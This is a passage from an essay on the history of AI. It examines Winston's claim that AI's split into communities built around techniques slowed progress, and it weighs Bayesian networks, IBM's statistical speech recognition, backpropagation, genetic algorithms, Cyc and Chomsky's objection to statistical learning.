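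Sloman's account fits the evidence better than treating the split as only a cause or only an effect. It also fits Minsky's view that rapid progress had stopped by about 1980, too early for a conference founded in 1985 to have been the cause. The split is an even less likely cause of the market crash. The first meetings were held only about a year before Symbolics began losing money, and customers deciding whether to buy a Lisp machine had no reason to care where researchers presented their papers. If the split did harm, it was mainly to research in the 1990s and later.

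### Researchers whom AI had already excluded

Winston's word "Balkanization" implies that the pieces had once belonged together. For neural networks this was true only in the 1950s. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, which gave AI its name, listed "neuron nets" as a topic, and the organisers invited Minsky because of his early work on them. Frank Rosenblatt, who built the best-known early network, was at first as prominent as Minsky and McCarthy. The American military funded his machine, which took in 400-pixel images and learned to recognise patterns by adjusting 512 weights.

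In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book showing that networks with one layer of adjustable weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns. Rosenblatt died soon afterwards. By the 1980s neural networks had disappeared from AI textbooks, and Haigh writes that this change in the definition of AI drove them out of most computer science departments. When Haigh interviewed the AI group at Manchester University as a student in 1994, the group's professor described neural networks as AI's most recent success, although they were older than the term "artificial intelligence".

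The work had continued elsewhere. The historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, whose research Haigh summarises, argues that pattern recognition had always been a community largely separate from AI, often based in engineering schools. The people who revived neural networks in the 1980s fit this description fairly well. David Rumelhart was a psychologist, and Manchester's specialists came from electrical engineering and physics. Hinton is an exception, since he had trained in AI as well as psychology and was teaching at Carnegie Mellon. IEEE societies sponsored the San Diego conference, which also suggests that neural network research belonged most naturally to engineering.

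Genetic algorithms and probability had closer ties to AI. Judea Pearl was an established expert on heuristic search, a central topic of symbolic AI, before he turned to probability in the 1980s. According to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, leading researchers from both the logical and the neural network camps adopted Pearl's approach within a few years. It is hard to call this a lasting split, since the researchers who favored probability won over much of the mainstream they had argued with.

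Neural network research did stay separate from the rest of AI. In 2011, the year of Winston's talk, Michael Wooldridge chaired the main European AI conference and tried to recruit machine learning specialists to its programme committee, but few were interested. Winston was therefore right about the division but dated it too late. The neural network conferences of 1987 mostly gave a meeting place to people who had already been outside the AI community for over a decade.

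His mechanism could still have worked. A young researcher who wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning in 1990 faced two communities with different conferences, whichever side had first stopped engaging with the other, and the effect on that person's career was the same. But the remedy would have been different, because asking neural network researchers to think about broad problems would have done little good if the people who worked on those problems would not listen to them.

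### Whether funders minded

Hendler, an AI researcher, warned that splitting into ever smaller and often competing societies was "the kiss of death for the field and for future funding". However, Roland and Shiman do not include fragmentation among the reasons they report for DARPA's cuts.

Schwartz's neural modelling programme even helped one of the newer communities, and DARPA published a study of neural networks in 1988. A sponsor who had lost confidence in hand-written rules benefited because other researchers had been working on an alternative.

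Division could cause a field to lose funding even if no official cited it as the reason. Visits from a few leading researchers had helped persuade Boehm to restore DARPA's AI budget, but a few people would have more trouble speaking for a field whose researchers disagreed about what counted as AI. AAAI's leaders seem to have worried about this. Grosz recalled that their main task from 1993 to 1995 was to draft a plan for AI that the widest possible range of researchers would endorse.

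Sponsors may also have encouraged specialisation. Senator says that during the winter they tended to fund particular areas, such as image understanding, language and planning, more than general approaches. Most of these areas are defined by a problem rather than a technique, so this fits Brooks's complaint better than Winston's.

### Counting advertisements, grants and citations

Winston's claim about hiring would be the easiest to check. Someone could count how many of the advertisements for AI posts at American universities between about 1975 and 2000 named a technique, named a problem, or asked only for a specialist in AI. If Winston was right, the share naming a technique should have risen soon after 1985. A rise that began only in the 1990s would suggest that departments were following a division that already existed.

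The National Science Foundation's award records could show the same for grants. The most useful figure would be the share of money that went to projects combining several techniques or abilities, such as vision and language. Applications would be better evidence than awards because they would show whether researchers had stopped proposing such projects or reviewers had stopped approving them.

Citation counts need to be adjusted for the size of each community. Suppose papers on genetic algorithms were 5% of all AI papers in 1990 but received 60% of the citations in other papers on genetic algorithms. Researchers would then be citing their own community at twelve times its share of the literature. Any speciality will favor its own papers to some extent, so the useful comparison is with language and vision over the same years. Winston's explanation is right only if this preference grew faster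 in the communities built around techniques.

Counts based only on AI conferences would miss most neural network research before 1987, which appeared in engineering and psychology journals, so the split would look more sudden than it was. Publication records could also show who left mainstream AI and when. If many of the people at the first neural network conferences had published at AAAI in the early 1980s and then stopped, mainstream AI lost them in the way Winston described. If most had never published there, the field had lost them, or their teachers, long before.

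## Did the split into techniques slow progress?

Winston's main objection to the split was that people who gather around a technique work on whatever it can already do and neglect the fundamental problems. The later history of neural networks is strong evidence against this. The general-purpose AI systems of 2026 descend from the work of a small community that kept to one technique for decades, testing it on problems as narrow as reading postcodes. But none of the other techniques Winston named got as far by itself. He also judged progress by how well people understood human intelligence, and building a capable system doesn't necessarily improve that understanding.

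### Probabilistic inference

According to a report on his Turing Award in Communications of the ACM, Pearl felt sure that people reason with something like probabilities. Most AI researchers thought the calculations were impractical, but Pearl reasoned that if people could do them, there had to be a shortcut. He took a hint from psychological theories of how children learn to read and developed Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows usually run from causes to effects.

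Pearl's best-known example concerns a burglar alarm that small earthquakes sometimes set off. Two neighbours, John and Mary, have promised to phone the owner at work if they hear it. John sometimes mistakes a ringing telephone for the alarm, and Mary plays loud music and sometimes misses it. A University of Miami page lists the probabilities, which can be read as the chances on any one day:

| Event | Circumstances | Probability |
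|---|---|---|
| Burglary | Any day | 0.001 |
| Earthquake | Any day | 0.002 |
| Alarm sounds | Burglary and earthquake | 0.95 |
| Alarm sounds | Burglary only | 0.94 |
| Alarm sounds | Earthquake only | 0.29 |
| Alarm sounds | Neither | 0.001 |
| John calls | Alarm sounding | 0.90 |
| John calls | Alarm silent | 0.05 |
| Mary calls | Alarm sounding | 0.70 |
| Mary calls | Alarm silent | 0.01 |

Suppose both neighbours call. Out of a million days, about 1,000 will have a burglary, and both neighbours will call on about 592 of those. They will also both call on about 1,492 of the other 999,000 days, mostly because something else set off the alarm, so the chance of a burglary is 592 out of 2,084, or 28%. *Probabilistic Reasoning*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, gives the same answer. If the owner then hears that there has been an earthquake, the chance falls to about 0.3%, because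 the earthquake explains the calls. An expert system with a rule that two calls mean a burglary would need another rule for earthquakes, and more for anything else that could set off the alarm.

The network needs fewer numbers because it leaves out arrows between events that don't directly affect each other. John's decision to call depends only on whether he hears the alarm, so nobody has to work out how often he calls during an earthquake when Mary is silent. The network needs ten numbers, while a full table of every combination would need 31. With 30 variables, each with five direct causes, a network needs 960 numbers and the full table more than a billion.

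Some expert systems had already attached degrees of confidence to their conclusions, but those numbers could contradict one another. Charniak (1991), in *Bayesian Networks without Tears*, notes that the builders of Prospector, a geology program, had to devise special methods to handle this. The probabilities in a Bayesian network are always consistent, but Charniak warned that some networks with only tens of variables took too long to evaluate.

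Charniak's article also contains good evidence for Winston's view. Three years after Pearl's book, Charniak wrote that the ideas had "not spread much beyond the research community responsible for them", probably because they were hard to understand. He wrote the article, which appeared in AAAI's magazine, to change that. But he also listed applications to medical diagnosis, language and vision, so this community was still working on AI's old problems.

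The isolation did not last long. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, which emphasized probability, quickly became the standard one. By the time Pearl received his award, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research was crediting him with helping to change the nature of the field.

Bayesian networks did not lead to general intelligence by themselves, but working on the technique led Pearl to fundamental questions about human thought. He went on to study cause and effect, including questions such as whether someone who took an aspirin and got a stomach ache would have been better off without the aspirin.

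### Speech recognition at IBM

IBM's speech group formed around a problem, as Winston would have wanted, but it succeeded by dropping the knowledge about the world that most AI researchers thought the problem required. In 1977 the linguist Yorick Wilks observed that almost all AI language programs strongly emphasized knowledge. A favourite example was "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". To parse both correctly, a program apparently needed the information that fruit flies exist and time flies don't. Researchers never managed to write down enough knowledge of this kind.

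Fred Jelinek's group at IBM used statistics about which words follow which to transcribe speech. "Ate" and "eight" sound the same, but if "ate" follows "she" 500 times as often in a large collection of text, the program should write "she ate", which it can do without any information about eating. Jelinek joked that the system improved whenever he fired a linguist. The group struggled to find enough text in electronic form, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM. Its best source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust cases.

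In the late 1980s IBM applied similar methods to translation, with equally good results. By the end of the 1990s Dragon NaturallySpeaking, built by veterans of the speech groups at IBM and Carnegie Mellon, could transcribe continuous speech on a home computer. Apple's assistant Siri brought the same basic approach to smartphones in 2011.

IBM did not think of this work as AI, so people who judged the field by AI conferences might have missed some of the best progress of Winston's twenty slow years.

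Researchers could also abandon a technique that wasn't working. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Norvig recalls trying for about 14 years to make language programs work with logical rules before he began using probabilities. He saw everyone around him make the same change, and saw nobody switch from probabilities to rules.

### From backpropagation to general-purpose models

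Neural networks with hidden layers between input and output can recognise patterns that Rosenblatt's machine could not. But when such a network gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell which of its many weights, the strengths of its connections, to change. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors*, presented a method for working this out:

1. The network computes an output for a training example.
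2. The program measures how far this is from the right answer.
3. Working backwards from the output, the program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error.
4. It moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with more examples.

Suppose a tiny network has one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input is 1 and the first weight is 0.5, so the hidden unit's value is 0.5. The second weight is 0.8, so the output is 0.4. If the right answer is 1, the output is 0.6 too low.

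Raising the second weight raises the output by half as much, because the hidden unit's value is 0.5. Raising the first weight raises the output by 0.8 times as much, because its effect is multiplied by the second weight, which is 0.8. The program multiplies each effect by the shortfall of 0.6 and by a small step size, say 0.1. The second weight goes up by 0.03 and the first by 0.048. The new output is 0.548 × 0.83, or about 0.455, which is closer to 1. Real networks also apply a curved function at each hidden unit, because several layers without one could do no more than a single layer.

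The backward order saves computation because the program reuses what it has calculated about later weights to find the effects of earlier ones. One backward pass therefore covers the whole network. Testing each weight separately in a network with a million weights would take a million runs for every step.

As the weights change, the hidden units come to represent useful features of the task, although nobody has specified them. According to LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, this mattered because engineers had until then usually designed by hand the part of a recognition program that picked out features such as strokes and loops. This took most of the effort, and they had to do it again for each new problem. Minsky made almost the same complaint about expert systems.

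The Bell Labs researchers were using digit reading, a very narrow problem, to get rid of the hand-made part that tied each program to one task. Researchers can make a technique more general even while testing it on small problems, which they choose because they are easy to measure. Winston's argument doesn't account for this possibility.

LeCun and colleagues found that neural networks read digits better than every other method they tested on the same data. Their commercial cheque reader handled several million cheques a day according to the paper's abstract, or millions a month according to its introduction. Besides reading digits, it had to find the amount on the cheque, separate touching digits, and choose a reading that made sense as a sum of money. Engineers normally built the parts for these tasks separately and adjusted them by hand to work together, but LeCun's group trained them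 together by passing the error back through the whole system. At least for cheques, researchers devoted to one technique had already studied how the parts of AI worked together when Brachman worried in 2006 that nobody would.

Neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s, according to Haigh. Hinton in Toronto, LeCun in New York, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano led groups that kept developing them. Hinton called networks with many hidden layers "deep learning".

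These networks could also improve on how speech programs predicted words. Norvig points out that with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a table of how likely each word is after every possible pair of words needs a quadrillion entries. Almost all of those three-word combinations have never appeared in any text. A neural network calculates the probabilities from weights that all phrases share, so what it learns from one phrase can help with similar ones. Today's language models are large neural networks, first trained by backpropagation to predict the next piece of a text and then trained further to be useful. They combine neural networks with the word prediction used in speech programs, two lines of work that developed mostly outside mainstream AI.

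As of late 2026, a single model of this kind can hold a conversation, translate, write working software, interpret photographs and prove new theorems. It can also handle Winston's examples of Sebastian's kiss and the cat under the leaking tap, which seemed to need language, vision and everyday knowledge together.

This is very hard to reconcile with the idea that work centred on a technique could not lead to general abilities. But it doesn't show that such work usually does, since people pay attention to neural networks today because they succeeded.

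### Genetic algorithms

Genetic algorithms attracted similar excitement in the 1990s, but much less came of them. Haigh describes them as essentially a way of improving a solution step by step, with biological terms that made them sound more exciting. In a 1996 AI textbook, the philosopher Andy Clark named three main approaches to AI: symbolic AI, neural networks and artificial life. He counted genetic algorithms as part of artificial life, whose researchers hoped to study living and simulated systems with the same ideas.

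The ecologist Tom Ray created Tierra, a celebrated artificial-life project. It filled a simulated computer with programs that copied themselves, sometimes with errors, and competed for memory and processor time. Ray claimed that the programs evolved in the same patterns as biological populations, only much faster. Artificial life later faded as a unifying science, although biologists still simulate living processes.

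Genetic algorithms probably fell behind backpropagation because they get little information from each trial. Suppose two candidate networks, each with a million weights, score 71 and 68 on a test. A genetic algorithm uses only the scores, which show that the first network is better, whereas backpropagation calculates whether to raise or lower each weight. Backpropagation needs a problem in which small changes to the weights have smooth, calculable effects. A genetic algorithm can still be useful when those effects can't be calculated, for example when an engineer can only simulate each design and measure how well it works.

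This record fits Winston's complaint quite well. Researchers formed a community around a technique, held conferences on it for years, and did not get close to general intelligence. But he would also have to show that the same people would have achieved more by working on a fundamental problem, and the main attempt to do that did not go well either.

### Cyc and the problem of common sense

Lenat worked for decades on the kind of fundamental problem Winston wanted. His project, Cyc, was meant to supply the common sense that expert systems lacked. Lenat estimated that writing down an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. He expected that the program could then use that knowledge to learn the rest from books and newspapers.

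Haigh says in his earlier Communications of the ACM column that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC, the industrial consortium, starting in 1983. Those figures may cover the whole consortium, because 400 people would have put in 2,000 person-years by 1988. If they were all working on Cyc, Lenat's estimate was far too low.

The project moved to a private company in 1994, as MCC was breaking up, and that company still develops Cyc. Cyc has grown to 30 million rules, nearly 5,000 times as many as XCON had in 1988. Haigh writes that Lenat's grand vision did not materialise, partly because a single consistent body of knowledge proved impossible to build. Many common-sense statements are true in one setting and false in another. For example, the statement that dead people don't talk is false in *Hamlet*, where the ghost of Hamlet's father speaks.

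Lenat expected a program to need common sense before it could learn much from reading. Language models instead acquired a good deal of common sense from their training text.

Cyc is an imperfect test of Winston's advice because Lenat was committed to a technique as well as a problem. But anyone who works on a problem has to use some technique, and choosing an important problem doesn't help much if the technique is wrong. Winston could answer that the field should have tried many techniques on common sense, and that one disappointing project can't show what the others would have found.

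### Chomsky's objection

Capable systems alone would probably not have satisfied Winston. He ended his 2011 talk by saying that his approach would give people a much better understanding of how they themselves work. A language model can output that Sebastian touched Erin without imagining the scene, but Winston wanted to explain how people imagine it.

Chomsky made a similar point on the same panel when Pinker asked about statistical learning. In the InfiniteMIT transcript, he says that researchers had adopted a notion of success that was new in the history of science, "approximating unanalyzed data". His example is that a statistical analysis of enough film of swarming bees could predict the next swarm better than a bee scientist could. The bee scientist wouldn't care, he argues, because the aim is to find out how bees communicate, which takes experiments such as making bees fly to an island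 to see whether they leave a scent trail.

Chomsky accepted that statistics could help when combined with facts about language. In the 1950s he had assumed that listeners could find where words begin and end in speech by noticing where the next sound becomes hard to predict. Charles Yang later showed that in English this method basically finds syllables, but that it works much better with the added condition that each word has one main stress. Chomsky said he knew of no successes with statistics that didn't also use facts of this kind.

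Today's language models are a clear counterexample to that last claim, since they write grammatical English although nobody builds rules of grammar into them. Weaker evidence against Chomsky's view existed before them. In 1957 he argued that statistics on word sequences could not separate "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical, from the same words in reverse order, because neither had ever occurred. Norvig reports that Fernando Pereira trained a statistical model on newspapers in 2001 and found the grammatical version 200,000 times more probable. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model and books published before 1955, and still found it about 10,000 times more probable.

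The objection about understanding is harder to answer. Norvig agrees that engineering success is not the measure of science, but he counts it as evidence that something in the model is right. He also says people can learn from a model with billions of weights by studying where it fails and how its performance depends on the data, even if they can't interpret each weight. Pearl did more than almost anyone to bring probability into AI, but his criticism of current methods is close to Chomsky's. He has said these methods are "just fitting a curve to data", while a Bayesian network's answer can be justified by a chain of causes.

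The amount of data these models use also suggests that they don't learn as children do. Chomsky once put the length of childhood at 100 million seconds, a little over three years. A child who heard two words every second, even while asleep, would hear 200 million in that time. Norvig used a trillion words, 5,000 times as many, to check the spelling rule "I before E except after C".

Winston's claim therefore holds up better if the fundamental problem is to explain human thought than if it is to build a machine with general abilities. But the success of neural networks doesn't show that the split slowed the study of human thought. Researchers had struggled to explain how people understand stories long before the first of the new conferences met in 1985.

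### Whether a united field would have been faster

In 1998 LeCun and colleagues gave three reasons for the recent progress in handwriting recognition: cheap computers with fast arithmetic, large collections of examples, and learning methods that could use them. A better-organised field could have found the methods sooner, but it could not have done much to make computers cheaper and faster or to get large collections of examples earlier.

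They also give a rule for how much data a learning program needs. A program does worse on new examples than on those it trained on, and the gap between the two error rates is roughly

> gap = k × (h / P)^α

P is the number of training examples, h is the program's capacity (how complicated a pattern it can learn), k is a constant, and α is between 0.5 and 1. If α is 0.5, halving the gap takes four times as many examples. A program with ten times the capacity needs ten times as many examples to keep the gap the same. So a larger network was of limited use in 1990 without far more data than most researchers could get.

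IBM had to search through its own legal files to find 100 million words, and by 2011 Norvig could use a collection 10,000 times as large. Computers improved even more. If chips doubled in speed every eighteen months, they became about 160,000 times faster between the backpropagation paper of 1986 and 2012, around when neural networks took off. Even if AI researchers had cooperated well in 1990, they could not have trained anything like a modern language model.

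A united field might have progressed more slowly, because its leaders in the 1980s would probably have spent most of the money on symbolic AI. Separate conferences and journals let neural network researchers publish without having to persuade those leaders. The divided field also supported genetic algorithms, which achieved less, but nobody in 1990 could reliably tell which technique would work best.

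The best evidence that divisions slowed progress comes from the one between control theory and machine learning, which existed long before the conferences Winston blamed. LeCun and colleagues note that control theorists, who study how to steer machines and processes, had described the basic idea of backpropagation in the early 1960s. Machine learning researchers did not generally realise then that they could use it. They might have had the method twenty years earlier if they had read the right journals, although the computers of the 1960s could have trained only very small networks.

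### Rerunning the 1990s

Researchers could test part of this question by using the training methods of 2026 with only the data and computing power that a good laboratory had in 1995. If the resulting programs were barely better than those of 1995, hardware and data were holding the field back, and the split can't have slowed progress much. If they were far better, the field lacked ideas, and more contact between communities might have supplied some of them. Even then, researchers might not have been able to find the modern methods in 1995, because people found many of them by trying things out on fast computers.

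Comparing university departments would test Winston's explanation more directly. At Manchester in 1994, two of the AI group's seven members worked on neural networks, and another was so committed to formal logic that he thought AI should stand for "automated inference". If mixed groups like this one produced more of the ideas that later mattered than single-technique groups of the same size and budget, separation probably did harm. If their members mostly argued or ignored each other, it probably made little difference.

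Experiments could also help show whether language models help to explain people. Chomsky told the panel about a group in Milan that taught people invented rules of language. When a rule was of a kind that human languages use, the brain's language areas responded normally. When it was one that no human language uses, such as always putting the negative word third in the sentence, those areas didn't respond normally, and people seemed to treat the task as a puzzle. Researchers could train a network on both kinds of rule. If it learned them equally easily, its fluency would be little evidence of how people acquire language. If it had trouble with the same rules that people do, Chomsky's bee scientist would have a reason to look inside it.
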